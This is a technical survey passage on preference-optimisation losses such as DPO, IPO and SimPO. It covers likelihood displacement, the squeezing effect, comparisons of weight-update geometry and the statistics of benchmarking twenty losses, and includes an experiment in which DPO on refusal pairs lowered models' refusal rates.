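Razin and colleagues gave the name *likelihood displacement* to a fall in the chosen responses' average log-probability while the loss goes down. Earlier papers had blamed limited model capacity, the number of training examples or tokens, or the supervised training that usually precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that displacement needs none of these. They trained models on one prompt at a time, a statement to agree or disagree with in a single token. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts:

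| Model | Chosen, rejected | Chosen probability | Notable gains elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 99% → 3% | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

They call the third case benign because the probability went to answers with the same meaning, and they call the other three catastrophic. Experiments with IPO gave similar results.

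Yuan and colleagues had proved that the chosen response's probability rises when responses are single tokens, which seems to contradict this. But they assumed that only the network's last layer is trained, where each token has its own vector of weights, so their setup resembles the model with separate scores. Razin and colleagues also let training change the *hidden embedding*, the vector that the network computes from the text so far. A token's score is the dot product of this vector with the token's own vector, so training moves the hidden embedding towards the chosen token's vector and away from the rejected token's. Any other token whose vector points in the direction of this move gains too, as Yes did in the model with one shared number.

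For longer responses, they measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over each response's tokens,

$$\text{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

This is the same expression that determines whether the chosen response's probability falls under gradient entanglement, but with hidden embeddings instead of gradients. This version takes much less compute because it needs only one pass of the data through the model.

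Razin and colleagues tested the score by training on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of its range. On UltraFeedback, the log-probability of the chosen responses always fell more when the subset had higher scores, and it rose on the lowest-scoring pairs. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, a warning sign suggested in earlier work, didn't predict displacement.

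### A model trained to refuse

The most worrying result came from training models to refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train. They used a judge model to label each response as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to other responses, and used a reward model to rank pairs where both responses had the same label. They trained the model with DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

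On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on the test prompts were similar. These models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Those pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, much as the earlier pair trained it to prefer No to Never, and probability moved from both refusals to compliance.

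Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% also raised them, but keeping more lowered them again. Adding a supervised term to DPO on the full dataset also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. The low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one compliant response, so filtering may have helped partly by providing a clearer training signal.

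Razin and colleagues don't claim that such failures are universal, and they note that DPO has often improved instruction following. A fall in the chosen response's probability can also be correct. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference and have rewards of 1, 0 and 2. With $\beta=1$, the ideal RLHF policy gives them probabilities of 24%, 9% and 67%. If the data contain only a comparison of the first two, the chosen response should still fall from 33% to 24%, because the third has a higher reward.

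### The squeezing effect

In 2024, Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland identified another way for both responses to lose probability, which they named the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) traces it to *gradient ascent*, which here means training a model to make a response less likely. If the rejected token has probability $p_r$, a step of size $\eta$ against its log-probability lowers its score by $\eta(1-p_r)$ and raises every other token's score by $\eta p_j$, where $p_j$ is that token's probability. The most probable of these other tokens therefore gets the largest increase.

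For example, suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and a step of $\eta=5$ pushes down the last one, the rejected token. The first token rises to 92%, while the second and third fall to 7% and 1%. The first token gains 32 points, at most 5 of them from the rejected token and the rest from the two tokens that training didn't target.

DPO also pushes the chosen response up, and at the first token where the two responses differ, this push exactly cancels the boosts to the other tokens. After that token, the preceding text differs between the two responses, so the model's predictions differ too and the push no longer exactly cancels the boosts.

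*Easy negatives*, rejected responses that already have very low probability under the model, make the squeezing worse. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes this to the oversized gradient such responses produce. The gradient is large because of the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. In the four-token example, the gradient of the rejected token's log-probability with respect to the scores has length 1.16, compared with 0.14 for a token with probability 90% and only one alternative. DPO's pair weight doesn't correct for this at the start of training, when every pair has the same weight.

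*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) lists squeezing as one of three patterns. In another, the chosen and rejected responses both become less probable. In the third, a collapse, already improbable responses lose disproportionately more probability. The paper concludes that two policies can improve the same objective while redistributing probability in very different ways.

### What later work confirmed and corrected

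Later papers treat displacement as an established problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers for DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue and links it to pairs of similar responses.

Other pairs in the dataset also contribute to the fall in a chosen response's probability. When Kim and colleagues took one DPO step on a single pair, the chosen response became more probable and the rejected one less probable. After a step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses had become less probable, which they attribute partly to similarities in meaning between responses. Interactions between pairs can't be the only cause, because Razin and colleagues trained for longer on a single pair and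 the chosen response still became less probable.

We know less about where the probability goes. When the chosen response becomes less probable, the lost probability does not always go mainly to whichever response was most probable, although Jian and colleagues argue that it does. In the model with one shared number, No remains the most probable answer until the margin reaches 0.9, but it starts losing probability to Yes at a margin of 0.14. The chosen response's probability can also fall by more than the rejected one's, which they claim never happens. At a margin of 1, a small step lowers No's probability 2.6 times as much as Never's, although the margin still grows.

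Their experiment supports a weaker claim, that a response outside the data can gain probability even when the chosen responses do too. They asked the small Qwen model for 11 × 12 and built pairs from five correct and five incorrect answers. They left out the model's most probable answer, which was not a preferred one. DPO raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the incorrect ones, but it also raised the probability of the answer they had left out.

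Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a different diagnosis. They differentiate DPO's loss with respect to the two response probabilities instead of the parameters and find

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi(y_c)}\bigg/\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi(y_r)}=-\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi(y_c)}$$

If the chosen response is 20 times as probable as the rejected one, the loss is 20 times as sensitive to the rejected probability as to the chosen one. Ma and colleagues consider this *gradient imbalance* the root cause of DPO's weaknesses. However, every loss of the form $f(m)$ has the same ratio, because it comes from the logarithm in the margin. The ratio also cancels in the parameter gradient, because the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This leaves the pair direction, with equal weights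 on $g_c$ and $g_r$, so gradient imbalance can't explain why two pairwise losses train different policies. The proposed remedies do change the parameter step, because they weight the two gradients unequally.

### How small a change is enough?

Arka Pal and colleagues proposed DPOP in 2024, after seeing chosen responses lose probability when the two responses in a pair were nearly identical. DPOP adds a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on pairs whose chosen response has become less probable than it was under the reference model. In the notation of Yuan and colleagues, the penalty raises $A/B$ from 1 to $1+\lambda/\beta$ on those pairs.

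Even a small increase can reverse the chosen response's fall. Suppose $g_c$ has length 1, $g_r$ has length 1.25 and their cosine similarity is 0.85. Their dot product is 1.06, just above $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$. The next table gives the first-order changes in log-probability, per unit of step size, with and without 10% more weight on the chosen gradient:

| Step | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
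| $g_c-g_r$ | −0.06 | −0.50 | +0.44 |
| $1.1\,g_c-g_r$ | +0.04 | −0.39 | +0.43 |

The two steps have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and widen the margin almost equally fast, but one lowers the probability of the chosen response and the other raises it. At DPO's first step with $\beta=0.1$, adding a supervised term with a coefficient of only 0.005 produces this difference. The term's relative weight then grows with the margin.

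Such terms can also change the outcome in experiments. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset. The probability of the chosen responses fell under DPO and R-DPO and rose under CPO, DPOP, SLiC and RRHF, another loss with a supervised term. These methods also differ in other ways, so the refusal experiment is cleaner evidence. In that experiment, Razin and colleagues added a supervised term to DPO on the same data, and the drop in refusals disappeared. Neither paper reports how far the added terms turned the full-batch gradient, so the results do not yet show that a tiny turn caused the change in outcome.

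Ma and colleagues come closer to testing a small turn. One of their variants multiplies the chosen gradient by at most 1.3 without changing the loss's value. If $g_c$ and $g_r$ are equally long, this turns a single-pair step by no more than 7.4 degrees when they are perpendicular, but the turn can reach 30 degrees when their cosine similarity is 0.9. On SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, the variant lowered a seven-billion-parameter Llama model's average harm score from −1.94 to −2.55, where lower is better, and raised its helpfulness score from −0.69 to −0.21. They give one result per method without reporting variation between seeds, and they did not measure the chosen responses' probabilities.

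Larger repairs combine several changes. Jian and colleagues add a supervised objective and penalise rejected gradients that are longer than the chosen ones. When the chosen gradient is at least as long, gradient entanglement can't lower the chosen response's probability. On GSM8K, the small Qwen model scored 44.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 35.4% when DPO followed it, and 49.3% with their method instead. The corresponding scores for a one-billion-parameter Llama model were 50.5%, 49.6% and 54.4%. Their method trains the main network's weights as well as the adapters, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the supervised objective.

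Methods from 2026 continue this approach. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) builds on Yuan and colleagues' general loss, including its optional term for the chosen response. *SLIME* (2026) directly raises the probability of the chosen response, stops penalising the rejected one once its tokens are probable enough, and stops widening the margin beyond a fixed limit. *GAW-PO* (2026) protects individual tokens in the rejected response whose gradients align with the gradient of the paired chosen response or with the average gradient over all chosen responses. Replacing that average with four cluster averages raised its benchmark score only from 47.82 to 47.94, and using two clusters did worse than using one average.

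## What trained weight updates show

One can measure how differently two losses change a model by training a copy with each and finding the angle between the two weight updates. Two papers from 2026 did this for language models. Neither compared DPO with another pairwise loss, but one compared losses whose gradients lie along the same line on every token, which addresses nearly the same question.

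### Angles in billions of dimensions

Random directions in a very large space are almost always close to perpendicular. If we rotate the axes so that a fixed unit vector lies along the first one, its cosine similarity with a random unit vector is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the random vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages $1/d$. A typical cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, or 0.00003 when $d$ is a billion.

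A cosine of 0.06 between two updates of that size can't be a coincidence, since it is about 2,000 times the typical value for unrelated directions. The updates are still nearly perpendicular, because the component of one along the other has only 6% of the first update's length.

The near-zero values make weak effects hard to see. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether some fine-tuning examples push a safety-trained model back towards its pretrained version. They computed the cosine over only the 1,000 parameters that safety training had changed most, where two random directions typically have a cosine of 0.03. In part of the last layer of a Qwen2.5 model, examples with large gradients had an average cosine of 0.119 with the direction back to the pretrained model, and examples with moderate gradients had 0.104.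 In the middle layers, both were about zero. This method makes small effects visible, but its results apply only to the selected parameters.

### Six losses on the same solutions

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, by Aleksandr Nikolich and colleagues, compares six ways to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote four solutions to each problem, and a program marked the final answers right or wrong. All six methods drew on these solutions to train low-rank adapters on the Qwen3 model's 144 attention matrices. The runs used the same random seed, and the paper compares them at step 1,000.

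| Method | Treatment of the solutions | Cosine with SFT's update | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Raises the log-probability of all of them | 1 | 87–88% |
| RFT | Uses only the correct ones | 0.977 | 87–88% |
| RIFT | Weights each one by its reward | 0.967 | 87–88% |
| Offline GRPO | Weights each one by its reward relative to its group | about 0.74 | 87–88% |
| DFT | Multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability | 0.572 | 87–88% |
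| DPO | Contrasts a correct and an incorrect one | about 0.06 | 93.5% |

DFT is the most relevant case for losses that share a pair direction. Its gradient on a single token is SFT's gradient multiplied by $p$, the probability that the model already gives that token. Because $p$ is positive, the two gradients have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 on any single token, as DPO's and IPO's do on a pair whose margin is below IPO's target. Since $p\,\nabla\log p=\nabla p$, DFT raises the probability itself, while SFT raises its logarithm. Relative to SFT, DFT therefore gives a token with a probability of 0.9 eighteen times the weight of a token at 0.05. After 1,000 steps, the cosine similarity between the two weight updates had fallen to 0.57, an angle of 55 degrees.

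RFT also differs from SFT only in how it weights each solution, giving correct ones a weight of 1 and incorrect ones 0, yet its update stayed within 13 degrees of SFT's. If the teacher solved most of the problems, dropping the incorrect solutions removed little of the data, and even incorrect solutions share much of their format and style with correct ones. The effect of reweighting on the update's direction therefore depends on which weights change and how much the affected gradients differ from the rest.

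Offline GRPO combines SFT with a contrast between solutions. It weights a solution with reward $r_i$ by $r_i-\bar r+0.1$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the group. Writing $g_i$ for the gradient of the solution's log-probability, the step on one problem is

$$0.1\sum_i g_i+\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)\,g_i$$

The first sum is the SFT step at a tenth of its strength. The second is a weighted sum of pair directions, as in ordinary GRPO. If all four solutions are correct, only the SFT part remains. If three are correct, each correct solution has a weight of 0.35 and the incorrect one has a weight of −0.65.

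The part of offline GRPO's weight update perpendicular to SFT's was about 67% as long as the whole update, rising to between 79% and 86% in the last five layers. If that part had pointed in the same direction as DPO's update, the cosine between offline GRPO's and DPO's updates would have been about 0.7. But the cosine between DPO's update and any other method's was at most 0.13. Two losses that contrast right and wrong answers to the same problems can therefore produce nearly perpendicular updates, although these two runs also differed in learning rate and number of examples.

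### How much a high cosine tells us

The updates of SFT, RFT and RIFT were also similar in length, between 2.82 and 3.04. Two updates of equal length with a cosine of 0.977 still differ by a vector 21% as long as either update. This difference seems to have mattered little here, since the internal representations of the SFT and RIFT models were almost identical and the accuracies of all the methods except DPO were statistically indistinguishable.

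Nikolich and colleagues compared accuracy using McNemar's test, which considers only the questions that exactly one of two models answered correctly. It tests whether both models got about the same number of those questions right, so, like equal scores, it doesn't show that the models answered the same questions correctly.

If two runs start from the same weights and their updates have similar lengths, a high cosine between the updates is good evidence that the policies are similar. It isn't proof, because a small difference in direction can change whether a chosen response gains or loses probability. Measuring the KL divergence between the policies' response distributions would test their similarity directly.

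### Inputs, outputs and random seeds

A cosine summarises a whole update in one number, so it can't show where two updates differ. The singular value decomposition splits the change in a weight matrix into a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta W=\sum_k\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^\top$$

Each part adds the direction $u_k$ to the matrix's output in proportion to how much of the direction $v_k$ is in the input. The part with the largest $\sigma_k$ has the most influence. The cosine between two updates with only one part each would be the cosine between their output directions times the cosine between their input directions.

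Nikolich and colleagues compared the largest parts across all 144 matrices:

| Comparison | Whole update | Output direction | Input direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RFT, same seed | 0.977 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| SFT and DFT, same seed | 0.572 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.94 |
| SFT and DPO, same seed | about 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.66–0.70 |
| SFT and SFT, different seeds | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

The last row comes from a separate test at a low learning rate. Two SFT updates that differed only in random seed were as close to perpendicular as the SFT and DPO updates. At a learning rate 100 times higher, the cosine between the two SFT updates was still only 0.36, whereas the cosine between SFT and RFT updates with the same seed reached 0.996 in this test.

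The adapters explain the effect of the seed. An adapter represents the change in a matrix as a product $BA$, where $B$ starts at zero and $A$ starts with random entries. Let $G$ be the gradient with respect to the full matrix. The first step of plain gradient descent changes $B$ by a multiple of $-GA^\top$, which changes the full matrix by a multiple of

$$-G\,A^\top A$$

With rank 32, multiplying by $A^\top A$ keeps only the part of $G$ that acts on 32 random input directions. Most of the inputs in this model have 2,560 dimensions, and each seed gives a different 32 directions. The expected cosine between the steps from two seeds is therefore about 32/2,560, or 0.01, even though $G$ is the same. The multiplication doesn't affect the output side of $G$, which fits the measured agreement of 0.99.

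DPO and SFT show the opposite pattern, agreeing fairly well on the input direction and hardly at all on the output direction. The shared random $A$ accounts for only some of the agreement on inputs, because two random directions within the same 32 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.14. Sharing $A$ makes the updates more similar, so the seed can't explain the low cosine between SFT and DPO.

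*Principal angles* extend this comparison from single directions to subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to the pairs already chosen. Nikolich and colleagues compared the ten most influential output directions of each matrix. Between SFT and RFT, the median angle was 6.7 degrees for the closest pair and 36 degrees for the tenth. Between SFT and DPO, the medians were 54.6 and 90 degrees. In a space of this size, the closest directions in two random ten-dimensional subspaces would be about 80 to 85 degrees apart, so DPO's update shares a little of its output space with SFT's.

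Changing the learning rate also changes the update's direction. When Nikolich and colleagues multiplied SFT's learning rate by ten, the update became about three times as long, and its cosine with the original update was only about 0.55. Replacing SFT with DFT changed the direction about as much. This weakens their suggestion that a longer SFT run or a higher learning rate should reproduce any advantage of RIFT, because such a run would also change the update's direction.

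### Why DPO scored higher

DPO scored higher than SFT and offline GRPO because it preserved the model's accuracy, while they reduced it by more than six points. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that its different direction improved the model. When Nikolich and colleagues measured the trained models again alongside the original model, the original scored 94.0% on GSM8K, DPO 94.2%, SFT 87.6% and offline GRPO 87.3%.

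DPO's update was also about 13 times shorter than SFT's, so it may have done less damage because it changed the model less. Its learning rate was a tenth of the others' because training diverged at higher rates. Judging by the learning-rate test on SFT, the lower rate alone would make the update about three times shorter and lower the cosine to around 0.55, not 0.06.

DPO also had less data, with about 1,800 pairs compared with about 75,000 solutions for the other methods. With batches of 32, DPO had gone through its pairs about 18 times by step 1,000, while SFT had seen less than half of its data. Any of these differences could have affected both the direction of the update and the score. Comparing DPO with an SFT run stopped at the same update length would at least show whether the direction mattered.

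The evidence from harder problems is weaker still. On AIME 2026, DPO answered nine of 30 problems correctly (30.0%) in the main comparison and four (13.3%) in the one that included the starting model. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the angles followed a similar pattern and DPO led by five to seven points on GSM8K.

### Straight lines between models

Another way to compare two trained models is to interpolate between their parameters, measuring the loss at $(1-\alpha)\theta_A+\alpha\theta_B$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. If the loss doesn't rise above the level expected from the losses at the two ends, the models are *linearly connected*. *DiLoCo* (2023), a paper on training one model across distant computers, describes such connections as surprisingly easy to find between models fine-tuned from the same starting point. Linear connection is therefore weak evidence that two policies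 behave alike.

At the midpoint between the two SFT runs with different seeds, the loss was only 0.004 above the expected value. Nikolich and colleagues call these runs functionally the same solution, but the test shows only that the models between them also have a low loss. It doesn't compare the two policies' responses.

Their figures don't show a barrier in the usual sense between RIFT and DPO, although they also report a sharp one there. The loss was 2.25 for RIFT, 3.82 at the midpoint, 7.06 at the other intermediate point they report, and 8.64 for DPO. It rises towards DPO's value without exceeding it, and the midpoint value is below the average of the two ends.

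The high loss at the DPO end is a poor measure of that model's ability to solve problems. The loss measured how probable the correct final answer was immediately after the question, but the DPO model tended to write a long solution first. The median length of its correct AIME responses was 5,100 characters, compared with 1,100 for SFT. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), which interpolated between models trained with different data orders and initialisations, found that loss and task performance generally followed the same trend, whereas here the model with the highest loss had the highest accuracy.

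*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the models' internal representations. Run both models on the same prompts, and store the hidden states from one layer as the rows of matrices $X$ and $Y$, after subtracting the average row from each. Linear CKA is then

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert}$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) equals 1 when one set of states is a rotated or uniformly scaled copy of the other. Unlike the cosine between weight updates, it can therefore be high for two models that reach the same representations through different weights.

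On 100 GSM8K prompts, CKA between SFT and RIFT was above 0.99 in every layer. Between DPO and either DFT or offline GRPO, it began near 0.93 and fell to about 0.45 in the last third of the network. In the late layers of the Llama model, it was about 0.62. These figures show that DPO's model differs internally from the others, but they don't show that DPO changed the model more. DPO made a much shorter update, so the other methods may have moved the model further from its starting point.

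### Near-perpendicular updates with similar scores

Nikolich and colleagues also trained the model with online GRPO, which generates its own solutions during training. Its weight update had a cosine similarity of 0.025 with SFT's, compared with 0.74 for offline GRPO. They infer that SFT and the offline methods produce similar updates partly because all of them train on the same fixed solutions. But the online run differed in more than the source of its solutions. It lasted 600 steps, and the paper gives its learning rate as $10^{-6}$ in one place and $10^{-5}$ in another, compared with $5\times10^{-6}$ for SFT.

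The weight updates from online GRPO and its variant DAPO had a cosine of −0.16, although the two models scored 93.3% and 93.7% on GSM8K. Both updates were also nearly orthogonal to the SFT update. Both models stayed within a percentage point of the starting model's score, so the similar scores may mean only that neither run did much harm.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, give a stronger example, because their training greatly improved some of the scores. They compared GRPO with *evolution strategies* (ES), a method that uses no gradients. At each step, ES makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to the weights of each, and scores the copies on the task. It then moves the model towards the noise that led to high scores and away from the noise that led to low ones. With the same four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 200 training examples per task,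 the accuracies were:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

They then trained the model on the four tasks in turn, with 100 ES steps per task. The cosine between the ES and GRPO updates was 0.0001 after Countdown and 0.00027 after all four tasks. Random directions in a space this large typically have a cosine of about 0.000016. The ES update was also 87 to 107 times as long as the GRPO update. Even so, accuracy didn't drop sharply anywhere on the straight line between the final models.

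Their explanation is that ES mostly takes a random walk. The reward hardly depends on most directions in parameter space, so nothing there corrects the noise that each step adds. If the step size is $\alpha$ and there are $N$ copies, one step adds a variance of $\alpha^2/N$ to every parameter. After $T$ independent steps in $d$ dimensions, the expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert^2=\frac{\alpha^2Td}{N}$$

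With $\alpha=0.00075$, $N=30$ and 4.02 billion parameters, the formula predicts a distance of 86.8 after 100 steps and 173.7 after 400. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3 and 173.0. The formula has no fitted constants, so this agreement is strong evidence that random movement accounts for nearly all of the distance.

On this account, the two methods' updates share a small component that improves task performance, and the noise in ES makes the full updates almost perpendicular. The measured cosine is smaller than the simplest version of this account predicts. After Countdown, GRPO's update had a length of 1.00. If ES had made the same update plus noise, the cosine would have been about 1/87, or 0.011, which is a hundred times the measured value.

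Suppose instead that the two updates share one component and are otherwise unrelated. Given the measured cosine, that component would have a length of $\sqrt{0.0001\times87.3\times1.00}$, or about 0.09, less than a tenth of GRPO's update. Then either most of GRPO's update is also unnecessary for the task, or ES improved the model partly through different changes. Hoy and colleagues' theory can't distinguish these possibilities because it treats GRPO as noiseless gradient descent. They reproduce the size of the measured cosine by assuming about 100 task-relevant dimensions, and leave a proper estimate of that number to later work.

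The models also behaved differently outside the tasks they had been trained on. After all four training stages, ES had lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO had raised it to 78.3%. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, ES raised the score from 79.7% to 81.9%, while GRPO lowered it to 78.4%. ES training on arithmetic and mathematics improved chemistry accuracy by about six points before any chemistry training, but GRPO had little such effect.

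Training on one task also shifted the ES model's responses to other tasks more than the GRPO model's. On average, a training stage caused 53% as much KL divergence on the other tasks as on its own task for ES, and 23% as much for GRPO. The size of that gap is uncertain because there were only three seeds and the standard deviations were 41 and 11 percentage points.

A low cosine between two weight updates is, on its own, very weak evidence about whether the trained policies are similar. Two SFT runs with different seeds had a cosine of 0.07 because their adapters started from different random values. The ES and GRPO updates had a cosine near zero, and the trained models had similar task scores but different general knowledge. In such cases, differences in the updates' lengths may matter more than the angle between them, since KL divergence grows with the square of a small update's length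 in any given direction.

### The missing comparison within the DPO family

Nikolich and colleagues left IPO, KTO, SimPO and Cal-DPO for future work. No later paper appears to have reported the cosine between the weight updates of DPO and any of these methods, or between their full-batch gradients during training.

The closest measurement concerns which parameters change. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models with the versions they were trained from. They counted a parameter as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. By that measure, 81% and 95% of parameters were unchanged in two DPO models, 81% and 96% in two KTO models, 87% in a SimPO model and 77% in an ORPO model.

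These models had different starting points and data, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the loss. The data seem to matter more than the loss, since DPO left only about 7% of parameters unchanged when the model hadn't first been fine-tuned on similar responses. Rounding may also hide some small changes, because in these models' 16-bit format a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001.

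Mukherjee and colleagues also trained all the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO using two different seeds. About 60% of the parameters that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Of the parameters that DPO changed, 59% also changed under PRIME, an online reinforcement-learning method trained on different data, compared with 23% expected by chance. This overlap doesn't measure the direction of the changes, so two runs that moved the same parameters in opposite directions would have an overlap of 100% and a cosine of −1.

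Suitable runs for the missing measurement already exist. The experiments in *GAW-PO* include DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO baselines, each trained for one epoch with batches of 128. DPO, IPO and SimPO used the same learning rate, while KTO used half of it because higher values made training worse. Anyone with the saved weights could compute the cosines between the weight updates in minutes.

Interpreting the trained weight updates would require a second seed for every loss, to show how much the update changes direction when the loss stays the same. With adapters, it would also require the same initial $A$ for every loss, or separate measurements of the input and output directions. Checkpoints from early in training would show whether the DPO and IPO updates start in similar directions and when they diverge. The results for RFT and DFT can't replace this measurement, because their cosines with SFT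 were 0.98 and 0.57 even though both differ from SFT only in non-negative weights. IPO can also give a pair a negative weight, which RFT and DFT can't do.

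## How the trained models behave

Nobody appears to have measured the angle between DPO's and IPO's weight updates, but several papers compare how the trained models perform. Li trained models with 20 losses, using the same code and data. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained models with eight losses and tuned each one separately. Both studies mostly compare benchmark scores, which are only a loose test of whether the policies are similar.

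### Twenty losses on one benchmark

Li trained an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on preference pairs made from the model's own attempts at GSM8K's training problems. Li ran each loss five times, with different random seeds and the loss's published default settings. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for DPO and seven of the other losses. The intervals in the last column are calculated from Li's means and standard deviations.

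| Loss | Mean accuracy (SD) | Difference from DPO | $p$ | 90% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% (0.6) | +4.1 | 0.013 | 2.0 to 6.3 |
| DPOP | 53.6% (1.8) | +3.9 | 0.019 | 1.4 to 6.3 |
| IPO | 52.4% (0.8) | +2.6 | 0.061 | 0.4 to 4.8 |
| cDPO | 50.7% (1.9) | +1.0 | 0.49 | −1.5 to 3.4 |
| Hinge | 49.9% (2.4) | +0.1 | 0.94 | −2.7 to 2.9 |
| DPO | 49.8% (2.3) | | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% (5.1) | −8.1 | 0.020 | −13.0 to −3.1 |
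| SimPO | 38.2% (2.1) | −11.5 | below 0.0001 | −14.1 to −9.0 |

The $p$-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two losses had the same true mean. With 19 comparisons, about one would fall below 0.05 by chance, so Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it to 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it performed worse. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO and that new loss functions bring negligible gains.

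DPO, IPO, cDPO and the hinge share a pair direction and a first full-batch gradient, and their means are within 2.6 points of each other. The two best and two worst losses all depart from that direction. ORPO uses odds and adds a supervised term, DPOP gives some chosen responses extra weight, and SimPO and its generalisation AlphaPO divide by length. This fits the idea that changing the direction matters more than changing the weights, although KTO and Cal-DPO also depart from the pair direction and finished in the middle. With 20 losses, it's also easy to find a pattern after the fact.

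The difference between IPO and DPO may be real even though it failed the test. In a separate set of three runs per loss, IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, and every IPO run beat every DPO run. Li estimates that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one point, which looks low for this pair at this scale.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "equivalent"

A non-significant difference between two losses can mean that they perform alike or that there were too few runs to tell. ORPO's gain of 4.1 points over DPO is very large, at 2.5 times the typical standard deviation of the two losses, but it still missed the corrected significance threshold. A confidence interval widened to match that threshold runs from about −2 to +10 points, so the data are compatible with ORPO being slightly worse than DPO or far better.

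DPO's standard deviation of 2.3 points is too large for five seeds to give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, contrary to what Li states. If both losses vary that much, the true difference must be about 4.6 points for an 80% chance of detection, or nearly 8 points at the corrected threshold. At the corrected threshold, this experiment would usually miss a true ORPO gain of 4.1 points.

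An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference too small to matter, and then assumes that the true difference is at least that large. Two one-sided tests try to reject this assumption, one for each direction. In practice, this amounts to calculating a 90% interval for the difference,

$$d\pm t\,\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{n}}$$

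and checking whether the whole interval lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. Here $d$ is the difference between the means, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations, $n$ is the number of seeds per loss and $t$ is about 2 for five seeds.

No variant passes the equivalence test with a margin of two points. The hinge loss has nearly the same mean as DPO, but the interval for their difference extends to 2.9 points. No variant could have passed, because DPO's variation between seeds alone makes every interval extend at least 2.1 points on either side of the difference. If two losses have the same true mean and the same standard deviation $s$, an 80% chance of passing with a margin of $\Delta$ requires about $17s^2/\Delta^2$ seeds for each loss. With $s=2.3$, that is about 23 seeds for a margin of two points and 90 for a margin of one.

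The table may also contain fewer independent runs than it appears to. Li found that the training code never passed its random seed to the PyTorch component that shuffles the data, so runs with different seeds saw the same examples in the same order. DPO scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds. After Li fixed the bug, the same seeds gave 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, all below the original score. SimPO's three corrected runs also scored below its original 43.4%. The ranking of the five retrained methods didn't change.

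Li reports that for 12 of the losses in the 20-loss comparison, all five seeds still ended with the same training loss, and attributes this to the same bug. Identical models that always choose the most probable token would give identical answers, yet every standard deviation in the table is at least 0.6. Li doesn't explain the discrepancy. If some of the five runs were copies of each other, the $p$-values for those losses are wrong.

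### Rankings that depend on size and scoring

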